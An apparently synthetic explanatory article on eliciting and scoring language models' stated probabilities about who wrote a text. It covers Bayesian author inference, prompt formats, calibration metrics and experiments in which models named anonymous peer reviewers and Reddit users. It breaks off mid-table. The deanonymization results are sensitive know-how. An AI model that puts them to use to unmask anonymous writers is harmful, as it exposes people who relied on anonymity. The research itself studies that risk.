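# Asking language models how likely it is that a given person wrote a text

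## What does it mean for a language model to give odds on who wrote a text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can guess who wrote an unsigned text, like a book review or forum comment. They can also give a probability that the guess is right, such as 40%. The guess may be a particular person, a type of person (a nurse or a teenager, for example) or another AI model.

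Researchers have asked models for these odds in more than one way. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of suspects, and asked for the author's name and a confidence between 0 and 1. This is open naming, in which the model has to produce the name itself. Researchers can instead supply a closed list of names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model receives a scientific paper's title and abstract along with five candidate authors, and splits its probability among them, for instance as 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The experimenters had first tried open naming, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent for statistics.

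The five names form a candidate set, and the numbers beside them are stated probabilities, which the literature also calls verbalized confidence. It is hard to say what such a number represents. It might be a good forecast of how often the model is right, or a report of something the model computes whenever it processes a text, even when nobody asks for odds. It might also be neither of these, and just be the sort of figure people tend to write in that context.

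### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If the tokens so far are x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, the model gives each possible next token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model computes these probabilities at every step, even when the text has nothing to do with probability.

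Developers first train the model on a huge collection of documents, adjusting it to give higher probability to the words that came next in each document. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document in which that question might appear, so it might write an answer or more exam questions. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. This produces the assistant model that the public uses.

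Some base-model behaviour remains after this process. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued with closing brackets and metadata from a programming notebook, as if the line were a field in a file, instead of writing a poem.

### Why prediction rewards guessing the writer

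If someone writes that they have evidence that rutabagas are sentient, you can predict their next sentence much better from some idea of what else a person with that belief would probably believe than from facts about root vegetables.

The example comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which also makes the general argument. People who write on the web disagree with one another, so web text as a whole is full of contradictions. But a single document usually has one author, with one set of beliefs and one purpose, so it is mostly consistent. A model that infers what sort of person is writing will therefore predict the rest of the document better. Pre-training rewards better prediction, so models can learn to do this without author labels. Andreas concludes that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever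 produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models generate.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions (type A), some believe a different set (type B), and some believe everything in both (type O). Each article is a string of ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next item in 10,000 of these articles, without labels for author type. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token still correctly identified the author's type for 98% of new articles.

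That is about as good as anyone could do. Suppose the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. A type-O author then has one chance in sixteen of opening with five propositions from the same side. A perfect reader would misclassify only those articles, which make up one in 48 of the total, and so would be right 98% of the time. The inferred type also affected what the network generated. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for type-A articles, it generated type-A propositions 89% of the time.

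For real text, which is messier, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found a single artificial neuron whose activity predicted, with 92% accuracy, whether a reviewer's rating was favourable. Whether a reviewer liked a product is only a small part of what there is to know about an author, and Andreas describes all the evidence as similarly narrow.

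### Bayes' rule for a list of suspects

Probability theory has a standard recipe for what a reader ought to believe about a writer. The reader begins with a prior, the belief in each candidate before seeing the text. The text then has a likelihood for each candidate: how probable it is that this person would produce these words. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the belief after reading:

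P(writer | text) = P(writer) × P(text | writer) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

In an example with three candidates, Ames has a probability of 0.5 before the text is read, Brandt 0.3 and Cole 0.2. Judging by the style, Brandt would be four times as likely as Ames to write these words, and Cole twice as likely as Ames.

| Candidate | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
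|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Brandt | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 57% |
| Cole | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 19% |

The products add up to 2.1, and dividing each by 2.1 gives the last column. Brandt is now more likely than Ames to be the author, but by less than the style alone would suggest, because Ames was more likely at the start.

Any particular page of prose is extremely improbable for any author, so only the ratios between the authors' likelihoods matter. These ratios multiply word by word. If each word is on average just 1% more probable from Brandt than from Ames, five hundred words give a ratio of about 145 to 1. The posteriors add up to 100% over the candidate set even when the real writer is Dunne, who isn't in it.

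Now let the reader predict the next word as well. Each candidate has habits, and the sensible forecast is an average of those habits, weighted by the posterior:

P(next word | text) = the sum over writers of P(next word | text, writer) × P(writer | text)

Suppose the next word must be either "while" or "whilst". Ames writes "whilst" 10% of the time, Brandt 80% and Cole 50%. The probability of "whilst" is 39% with the prior weights and 58% with the posterior weights. The belief about the writer therefore affects the probability of a word, even though no one has asked who the writer is.

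An observer could try to infer the weights behind such traces. The resulting distribution over writers is the implied posterior. One word is not enough to determine it, since weights of 32% on Ames, 68% on Brandt and 0% on Cole would also put "whilst" at 58%. Methods for reconstructing it therefore have to combine evidence from many words, or use the model's internal activations or its choices.

### The latent-author hypothesis

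One hypothesis is that language models do something like this calculation all the time. A model that processes a text would behave as if it held a probability distribution over possible writers, revised the distribution with every word, and predicted the next word by averaging over it. The writer would be a latent variable, meaning one that explains the text but does not appear in it. If the hypothesis is right, continuations should drift towards the habits of the most likely writers, more text should narrow the distribution, and a model should need more evidence before its predictions start to fit a rare type of writer than a common one.

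The best-known mathematical support is by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why a model given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" will complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that exercise. In their artificial world, each document has a randomly drawn hidden "concept" that governs how its words follow one another. A model that has learned this world perfectly must predict by averaging over concepts, weighting each by its posterior probability. As the prompt includes more examples, the weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially, if the concepts are different enough to tell apart. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) contains a related derivation linking the internal representations that next-word prediction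 produces to the posterior over hidden concepts.

These results are weaker evidence about real models than they might seem. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and any model that does so gives the Bayesian answers, however it works internally. Their hidden variable is also closer to a type of document (a set of short biographies, for example) than to an author, so applying the result to authors relies on an analogy, though a natural one.

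Experiments on small models can test more, because the experimenter knows the true prior and can compute the correct posterior. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of differently loaded dice. They found that the internal state was close to a blend of one fixed pattern per source, with blending weights close to the true posterior. This did not hold for sequences with long-range structure, in which the symbols of a balanced string of brackets were scattered among random ones, and ordinary prose has plenty of long-range structure. For a model trained on the web, nobody knows the prior over writers, so researchers can check that such weights move in the right direction as evidence comes in, but not that they are correct.

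Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on the behaviour of a full-sized, if fairly small, assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts held up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in which the answers fitted some unusual character, for instance one who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured the token probability of answering the next question in character. Bayes' rule makes a definite prediction here if one writes it in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite:

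log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If every example adds evidence, the log odds climb steadily and the probability traces an S-shape, staying almost flat at first, then rising suddenly, then levelling off. The model's behaviour followed such curves closely, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities on data held out from the fitting. But it departed from strict Bayesian updating, under which N consistent examples should count N times as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues had to let the evidence grow more slowly, in proportion to N raised to a power below one. Their formula also has several constants that they fitted to the data, and it describes average behaviour better than individual responses. So the model's token probabilities move as if it had a belief about who is speaking, but these results don't establish that it has one.

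The strictest version of the hypothesis is false. When the order of a set of examples carries no information, a Bayesian ends up with the same beliefs whatever the order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) explains that current language models break this rule, because reordering the examples can change their next-token probabilities. It also argues that a model can break the rule and still stay close to a Bayesian predictor in total predictive error. The hypothesis can therefore only be approximate, and how good the approximation is for writers, as opposed to dice and yes-or-no questions, has to be checked case by case.

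Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model, which holds that pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over characters and post-training shifts it towards versions of the Assistant that would give the reinforced replies. The current conversation then narrows the distribution further. They also describe a stronger version, in which post-training is only Bayesian conditioning on new evidence about the author, but judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

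### Three numbers that look alike

When a model states "70% Ames", at least three quantities are relevant. The first is the stated probability. The second is the implied posterior, the weight on Ames that an observer would reconstruct from the model's other behaviour. The third is how often Ames actually turns out to be the writer when the model makes a claim at 70%.

Calibration means that the stated probability matches that frequency. Faithfulness means that the stated probability matches the implied posterior, whether or not either probability is correct. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

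A researcher has 200 unsigned letters, of which Ames wrote 140 and Brandt 60. The model states "70% Ames" for every letter, which is perfectly calibrated because Ames wrote 70% of them. The researcher also has the model continue each letter. In 100 cases the continuations fit a weight of 95% on Ames, and in the other 100 a weight of 45%. Suppose these weights are calibrated too, so Ames wrote 95 letters in the first group and 45 in the second. The stated 70% is still unfaithful on every letter, because it never matches the weight that fits the continuations, and it leaves out the difference between the two groups that the continuations show.

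The same 200 letters could instead go to a model that continues each one as if Ames were 95% likely to be the writer, and that also answers 95% when asked. That answer correctly describes the model's own state, but as a forecast it is 25 points too high.

Calibration and faithfulness require different evidence. Calibration is a property of a batch of claims, because a single claim made at 70% is either true or false, and checking it requires an answer key that gives the real authors. Faithfulness can hold or fail for a single text, and checking it requires access to the model's other behaviour but no answer key. Desai and colleagues, for example, found that Claude Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% on public texts but named the right author for 27% of them. The stated figures were too low as forecasts. The comparison cannot show whether they were also unfaithful, because it uses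 only the model's answers and the true names.

Faithfulness also requires a single implied posterior for the stated probability to match. If a model's word choices imply 57% for Brandt and its behaviour in some other task implies 80%, there is no such posterior, and a stated probability can match at most one of the two figures.

### Answering a question about a text is a different act from continuing it

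A more basic reason to expect gaps is that a model has to write as a letter's author would to predict its next word, while an assistant model has to write as the Assistant would, about someone else's letter, to say who wrote it. Both outputs are built from token probabilities, but for different words in different contexts.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed the difference with a much simpler question. One can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model with perfect access to its own predictions would give the same probabilities both ways. The six models they tested did not, and the mismatch generally grew as the question became less like plain continuation. Those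 models were from the GPT-3 era and far weaker than today's, so the measured size of the gap is out of date. But nothing in next-word prediction guarantees that a model's answer about a text will match its probabilities for continuing it.

The two are related, however. For *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries in the voices of 22 characters, then asked the same model, in its ordinary Assistant role, whether it had written them. The probability of the answer "Me" was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Across the characters, this probability was lower the more the Assistant's uncertainty about each next word exceeded the character's own (a correlation of −0.81). Asvin G. interprets the wider pattern, which includes judgements the model made while playing a character, as an implicit comparison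 of likelihoods, much as in Bayes' rule. The evidence is correlational, and no one has located the mechanism. Predictability alone cannot explain the answers, because the model finds famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easy to predict but correctly denies having written them.

G. also notes that, in earlier research, some assistant models could recognise their own output while base models could not. Base models also have token probabilities, so these alone are not enough for a model to recognise its own output. Post-training seems to supply some of what a model needs to turn those probabilities into an answer.

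Post-training can also alter the predictions themselves. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the Assistant was given a harmless dice problem (heads) or asked to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had shifted the probabilities even though the words were the user's. Anyone who reconstructs an implied posterior from an assistant model's word probabilities may therefore pick up some of the Assistant's leanings along with any belief about the writer.

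Current models can also reason at length before answering a question, which they don't do when they simply continue a text. For Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy at naming the account from the same text rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. A probability stated after such reasoning may rest on clues and recollections that played no part in the model's word-by-word predictions. That could make it a better forecast of who wrote the text but a worse report of those predictions.

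## How are the probabilities obtained and scored, and how much does the wording matter?

A researcher who wants to know whether Ames, Brandt or Cole wrote an unsigned letter can ask a model for probabilities in several ways. Depending on the request, the model returns one probability or three, and the three may not add up to one. The format affects both the probabilities and how well they score.

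### A best guess and a confidence

A simple prompt would be "Who wrote this letter, Ames, Brandt or Cole? Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right." If the model answers "Brandt, 85", the researcher doesn't learn how the model would divide the other 15% between Ames and Cole.

The 85 is also less precise than it looks. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

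Every model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings bunched near the top and separated right from wrong less well. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. Dai and Wang conclude that the number a model gives most often is partly a default output rather than a fresh estimate for each question.

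Newer models have replaced these, and models differ in how often they give round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years. Ordinary chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time, reasoning models 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 18%. The task may affect how often models round, because they can calculate something from life expectancy but rarely have anything to calculate when they guess who wrote a letter.

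For open naming, the prompt could be "Who wrote this letter? Name the author and give your confidence from 0 to 1." The model may refuse or answer "anonymous". Claude Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of the texts that Desai and colleagues gave it. A researcher who drops such cases gets a higher accuracy than one who counts them as wrong. The name can also change from run to run. When Desai and colleagues ran the same Reddit comments five times, the model gave the same name every time for only a third of them, although its overall accuracy barely changed. So the confidence from a single run may be for a name that the model would not give again.

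They also prompt the model to list the evidence and weigh it in writing before giving a number. This makes the answer easier to inspect, but the number then depends on whichever clues the model happened to write down on that run.

### Splitting the probability over a list

To get a whole distribution, the researcher can write: "Ames, Brandt or Cole wrote this letter. Give each of them a probability. The three must add up to 1." *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a template of this kind for multiple-choice questions. Models do not always comply with the last sentence. When the numbers failed to add up, Michael and colleagues divided each one by the total:

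Pᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (the sum of all the stated numbers)

Dividing by the total turns stated values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. This is harmless if the values failed to sum to 1 only because of an arithmetic error. But the same division turns 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes Ames look fairly likely to have written the letter, when the original values may have meant that somebody else almost certainly did.

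The rescaling method also matters. Some researchers use a softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) warns that applying a softmax directly to small probabilities makes them more equal. The same 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would become 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the preference for Ames would nearly disappear.

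A "none of these" option lets a model assign probability to the writer being someone who is not on the list. To check whether the model uses the option well, the test must include texts by people who are not on the list. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) includes one such test, in which half the articles came from authors who were not among the targets. If the true writer is always on the list, the results apply only to someone who already knows that the writer is on it.

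A looser version of the list prompt reads: "Rank these candidates from most to least likely and give each a confidence score." *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* used similar wording. This prompt doesn't require the scores to be probabilities, so 0.4 might mean a 40% chance or just "fairly plausible". The ranking is safer to use because it stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order.

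A model may favour a name because of its position in the list. In the double-blind review study, shuffling the five names changed the share of correct first choices only from 40.4% to 39.5%. But individual answers can change from right to wrong and from wrong to right without changing the overall share much. Asking about each text with the names in several orders and averaging the answers would deal with both the position bias and the changes in individual answers.

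### One candidate at a time

Order effects disappear if the researcher asks "What is the probability that Brandt wrote this letter?" and then asks the same question about Ames and Cole, each in a separate conversation. The three answers can then add up to less than one, which leaves some probability that someone else wrote the letter, but they can also add up to more than one.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows nothing about a man called Kang Ji-hwan and might put 60% on the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% on 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its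 total confidence across the ten answers was higher, on average, for questions it had answered wrongly, as their explanation predicts.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that this may not be strictly irrational, because a question about Brandt in particular may mean that someone has reason to suspect Brandt. To correct for the effect, they divide each probability by the total, but only when the total exceeds one. Totals below one stay as they are, which leaves some probability that nobody on the list wrote the text. They also give less weight to alternatives that overlap, such as a writer's real name and pen name.

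Recent models do better at this, at least when the prompt contains all the evidence they need. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions such as which of three faults an inspection log points to. Each model gave a probability for each possibility in a separate conversation, and the probabilities almost always added up to nearly one. But to judge whether Brandt wrote a letter, a model must rely largely on what it remembers of Brandt's writing, which makes the task more like the trivia questions on which Qwen3-8B went wrong.

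Small changes of wording still had an effect. Potash compared a probability that the model gave directly with the same probability calculated from its other answers, using three openings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Across the wordings, the gap between the two figures had a standard deviation of 0.16 in log odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 4 and 15 percentage points near even odds. Longer reasoning did not bring more consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent models used between 4,400 and 7,200.

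Researchers sometimes ask whether a candidate fits the evidence rather than whether it is the right one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model playing a guessing game judged whether each possible animal fitted all the questions and answers so far. The experimenters counted unreadable replies (fewer than one in a thousand) as 0.5, discarded animals scoring below 0.2, and rescaled the remaining scores to add up to one.

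"Does the style fit Brandt?" is a question about likelihood, meaning how probable the style would be if Brandt had written the text. In the earlier example, the style ratio for Ames, Brandt and Cole was 1 : 4 : 2. Rescaling that ratio to sum to 100% would put Ames at 14% instead of 24%, because the ratio leaves out the priors.

### Words instead of numbers

People often prefer words to numbers. A model asked "How likely is it that Brandt wrote this letter? Answer in words" may reply that Brandt is "the likely author". To score that reply, someone has to turn "likely" into a number.

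Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model rated each expression ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of human readers. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but generally gave the others higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at about 37. People also disagree with one another about this word, some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

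If two opposite words are symmetric around 50, the numbers assigned to them should add up to 100. For "likely" and "unlikely", they added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. So when a model writes that Brandt is "unlikely" to be the author, a human reader will probably imagine a lower number than the model assigns to the word.

That conclusion assumes that a model uses the same scale when choosing words as when interpreting them. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new query what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models did worse.

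Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few expressions must apply each one to a range of numbers. If a model returns only k different numbers, its average error cannot fall below 25 ÷ k points. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its minimum was 1.7 points, and the rest of its 4.5-point average error came from inconsistency or badly spaced values.

When Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain their numbers, each model's ratings usually varied less between attempts, but the models disagreed more with one another. A few explanations were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 nano once put "impossible" at 90%, and GPT-OSS-20B, asked about "almost certain", instead estimated how often the exact wording of the prompt would occur in ordinary text.

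These tests used the words without any claim attached. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the accompanying statement as true. If a researcher uses a second model to convert "probably Brandt" into a percentage, the result may therefore partly reflect the second model's own estimate of whether Brandt wrote the text.

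### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a model gives Ames 0.6, Brandt 0.3 and Cole 0.1, and Brandt turns out to be the writer. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 for the true writer and 0 for everyone else:

Brier score = (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86

The log score, or log loss, depends only on the probability given to the true writer. Here the log loss is −ln(0.3), or 1.20. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss. A uniform guess of one third each has a Brier score of 0.67 and a log loss of 1.10 whoever the writer is, so it would have scored better than the model on this letter.

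That does not make it a bad forecast in general. The table shows its score for each possible writer and its average score over many letters if the three probabilities are right.

| True writer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Brandt | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Cole | 1.26 | 2.30 |
| Average, if the probabilities are right | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Uniform guess, any writer | 0.67 | 1.10 |

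Both scoring rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. If a model gives the true writer a probability of zero, the Brier score is at most 2, but the log loss is infinite. Models often state 0% or 100%, so researchers who work with logarithms usually cap the values first. Potash, for instance, limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 before converting them to log odds. Between 7% and 10% of each model's answers were at or beyond those limits.

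When the model gives only a best guess and one confidence, the Brier score is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. This version runs from 0 to 1, while the version for a list of probabilities runs from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Two other measures separate what the Brier score combines. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The researcher sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, usually ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

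ECE = the sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true − average stated probability|

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

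The 200 letters from the earlier example show why ECE is not enough. Ames wrote 95 of the 100 letters in one batch and 45 of the 100 in the other, and Brandt wrote the rest. Three invented forecasters state the probability that Ames wrote each letter. One always states the base rate, 70%. The other two can tell the batches apart, but only one states each batch's actual rate, while the other states probabilities 10 points too low.

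| Stated probability of Ames | ECE | AUROC | Brier score (0 to 1) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 95% or 45%, by batch | 0 | 0.80 | 0.148 | 0.44 |
| 85% or 35%, by batch | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.48 |

The AUROC of 0.80 comes from comparing each of Ames's 140 letters with each of Brandt's 60, which makes 8,400 pairs. Ames's letter has the higher probability in 5,225 pairs, and the two letters tie in 2,950. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (5,225 + 1,475) ÷ 8,400.

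The forecaster who always states 70% has a perfect ECE, better than that of the one who states 85% or 35%. But the constant 70% is useless for deciding which letters Ames wrote, because it depends only on the base rate. AUROC has the opposite weakness. It gives the same value to the two forecasters who can tell the batches apart, even though one is always 10 points off. The Brier score and log loss rank all three forecasters sensibly.

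ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also subtracted accuracy from average confidence. Across their question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. When a model uses only two or three numbers, as Dai and Wang observed, most bins are nearly empty, and a small shift in bin boundaries can change the ECE.

### The same answers, measured differently

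Researchers often compare a model's stated probability for an answer with its token probability for the same answer to see which better predicts whether the answer is right, but their conclusions conflict. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that which one predicts better can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same.

Kim and Kang used five small open models and four sets of factual questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then measured the guess's token probability, changing only the text that came before it and keeping the guess, its stated probability and its grade fixed. For example, if the guess was "George Eliot", they would measure how probable those words were after a bare question such as "Who wrote Middlemarch?" and again after the full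 prompt that had produced the guess. To allow for answers of different lengths, they took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Measure of confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probability has a higher AUROC than the token probability when the token probability is measured after the bare question, but a lower one when it is measured after the full prompt. Multiplying all the token probabilities by a constant would not change their AUROC, so the change of prompt must have changed how they rank the answers.

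The average ECE of the token probability looks the same in both rows only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, usually below the model's accuracy, and 0.732 after the full prompt, always above it. The low probabilities were therefore closer to the accuracy of models that got most questions wrong, while the high ones were usually closer for models that got most of them right. For a given model and question set, changing the preceding text moved the ECE difference between stated and token probability by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference's average size after the bare question (0.304). On each of the two measures, the change reversed which probability scored better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only reversals that the statistical intervals supported.

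The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. Most of the change came from telling the model to give a short guess and nothing else. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a plain question with a full sentence, which makes "George Eliot" on its own improbable even when the model can identify the author. Two prompts can therefore lead to different conclusions even if neither mentions confidence.

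The effect also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100 and in larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and less consistent in base models. When the models chose from lettered options, the effect mostly vanished for four of the five models, and the signal with the higher AUROC stayed the same in every case. This is encouraging for questions that ask a model to choose from a closed list of writers. Asking it to name a writer without a list is closer to the free answers that produced the large shifts. However, Kim and Kang did not test authorship questions or models that reason before they answer.

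A stricter rule for grading answers changed the ECE difference by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the full prompt. Varying the number of bins from 5 to 50 did not change how often the better signal switched.

Kim and Kang also tested the stated probability by filling in the guess themselves and letting the model write only the number. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer a probability 11 points higher than another accepted form. They gave standard correct answers only 6 points more on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the wrong answer the higher probability. Answers that made no sense for the question got low probabilities, averaging 18%. If the same holds for writers, a model asked about one candidate at a time might give "J. Brandt" and "Julia Brandt" different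 probabilities, and give the true writer a probability barely different from that of another plausible candidate.

The changing token probability is the more serious problem for faithfulness. A model whose stated probability for "Brandt" is 70% may assign the name a token probability of 15% after one prompt and 73% after another, and neither figure is necessarily its implied posterior. The name's token probability also depends on which answer format the model is likely to use, which is unrelated to who wrote the letter.

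Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and that researchers should measure token probability in the prompt where they intend to use it. They recommend that papers report that prompt in full, along with the prompt that produced the answer, the grading rule, the way of combining tokens, the ECE method and a ranking measure such as AUROC. They examined 15 methods from 12 published comparisons. For four of the methods, the researchers did not state the context in which they obtained the token probability or its equivalent. Of the other 11, six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did.

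## When a model names the writer, can its confidence be trusted?

Readers can mostly trust the confidence of the strongest model tested so far, although the numbers need reinterpreting. When that model, Claude Fable 5.2, names the author of an unsigned text with a confidence of 25% or more, it is right almost nine times in ten. At least one other model is wrong about half the time or more when it gives a confidence above 80%. Most of the evidence comes from the open-naming experiment by Desai and colleagues. They also tested whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, and one company's models from another's.

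### Naming an author from a single text

The experimenters wanted texts whose authors the models could not have memorised. Their largest set contains 15,136 reviews that researchers wrote in 2020 for papers submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers ever became public. One member of the team had co-chaired the conference programme, and only he had access to the reviews. Six researchers contributed 398 unpublished reviews they had written themselves. The texts in the other four sets appeared online in autumn 2026, after the models' training data ended.

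The prompt asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure. The table shows how often the name was right.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
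| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as a right answer, and for Reddit the model had to give the username. The ICML scoring allowed abbreviated first names, and with exact matching Fable 5.2 would score 50% instead of 55%.

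The figures for published reviews are low because about half of the reviews appear to be AI-generated. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 3.5% of those and for 39% of the rest.

Some texts also contain much better clues than others. When a published review cited the reviewer's own work, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time, compared with 17% for other reviews. The model also did better on longer stories, naming the writer of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

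### How the confidence compares with the results

On the four public sets combined, Fable 5.2's confidence averaged 17% and its accuracy 27%, but accuracy differed sharply between its more and less confident answers. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. They account for almost 22 of the 27 percentage points of overall accuracy (0.25 × 87). The other three quarters account for the remaining 5 points, so only about 7% of them were right.

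| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 25% | 87% |
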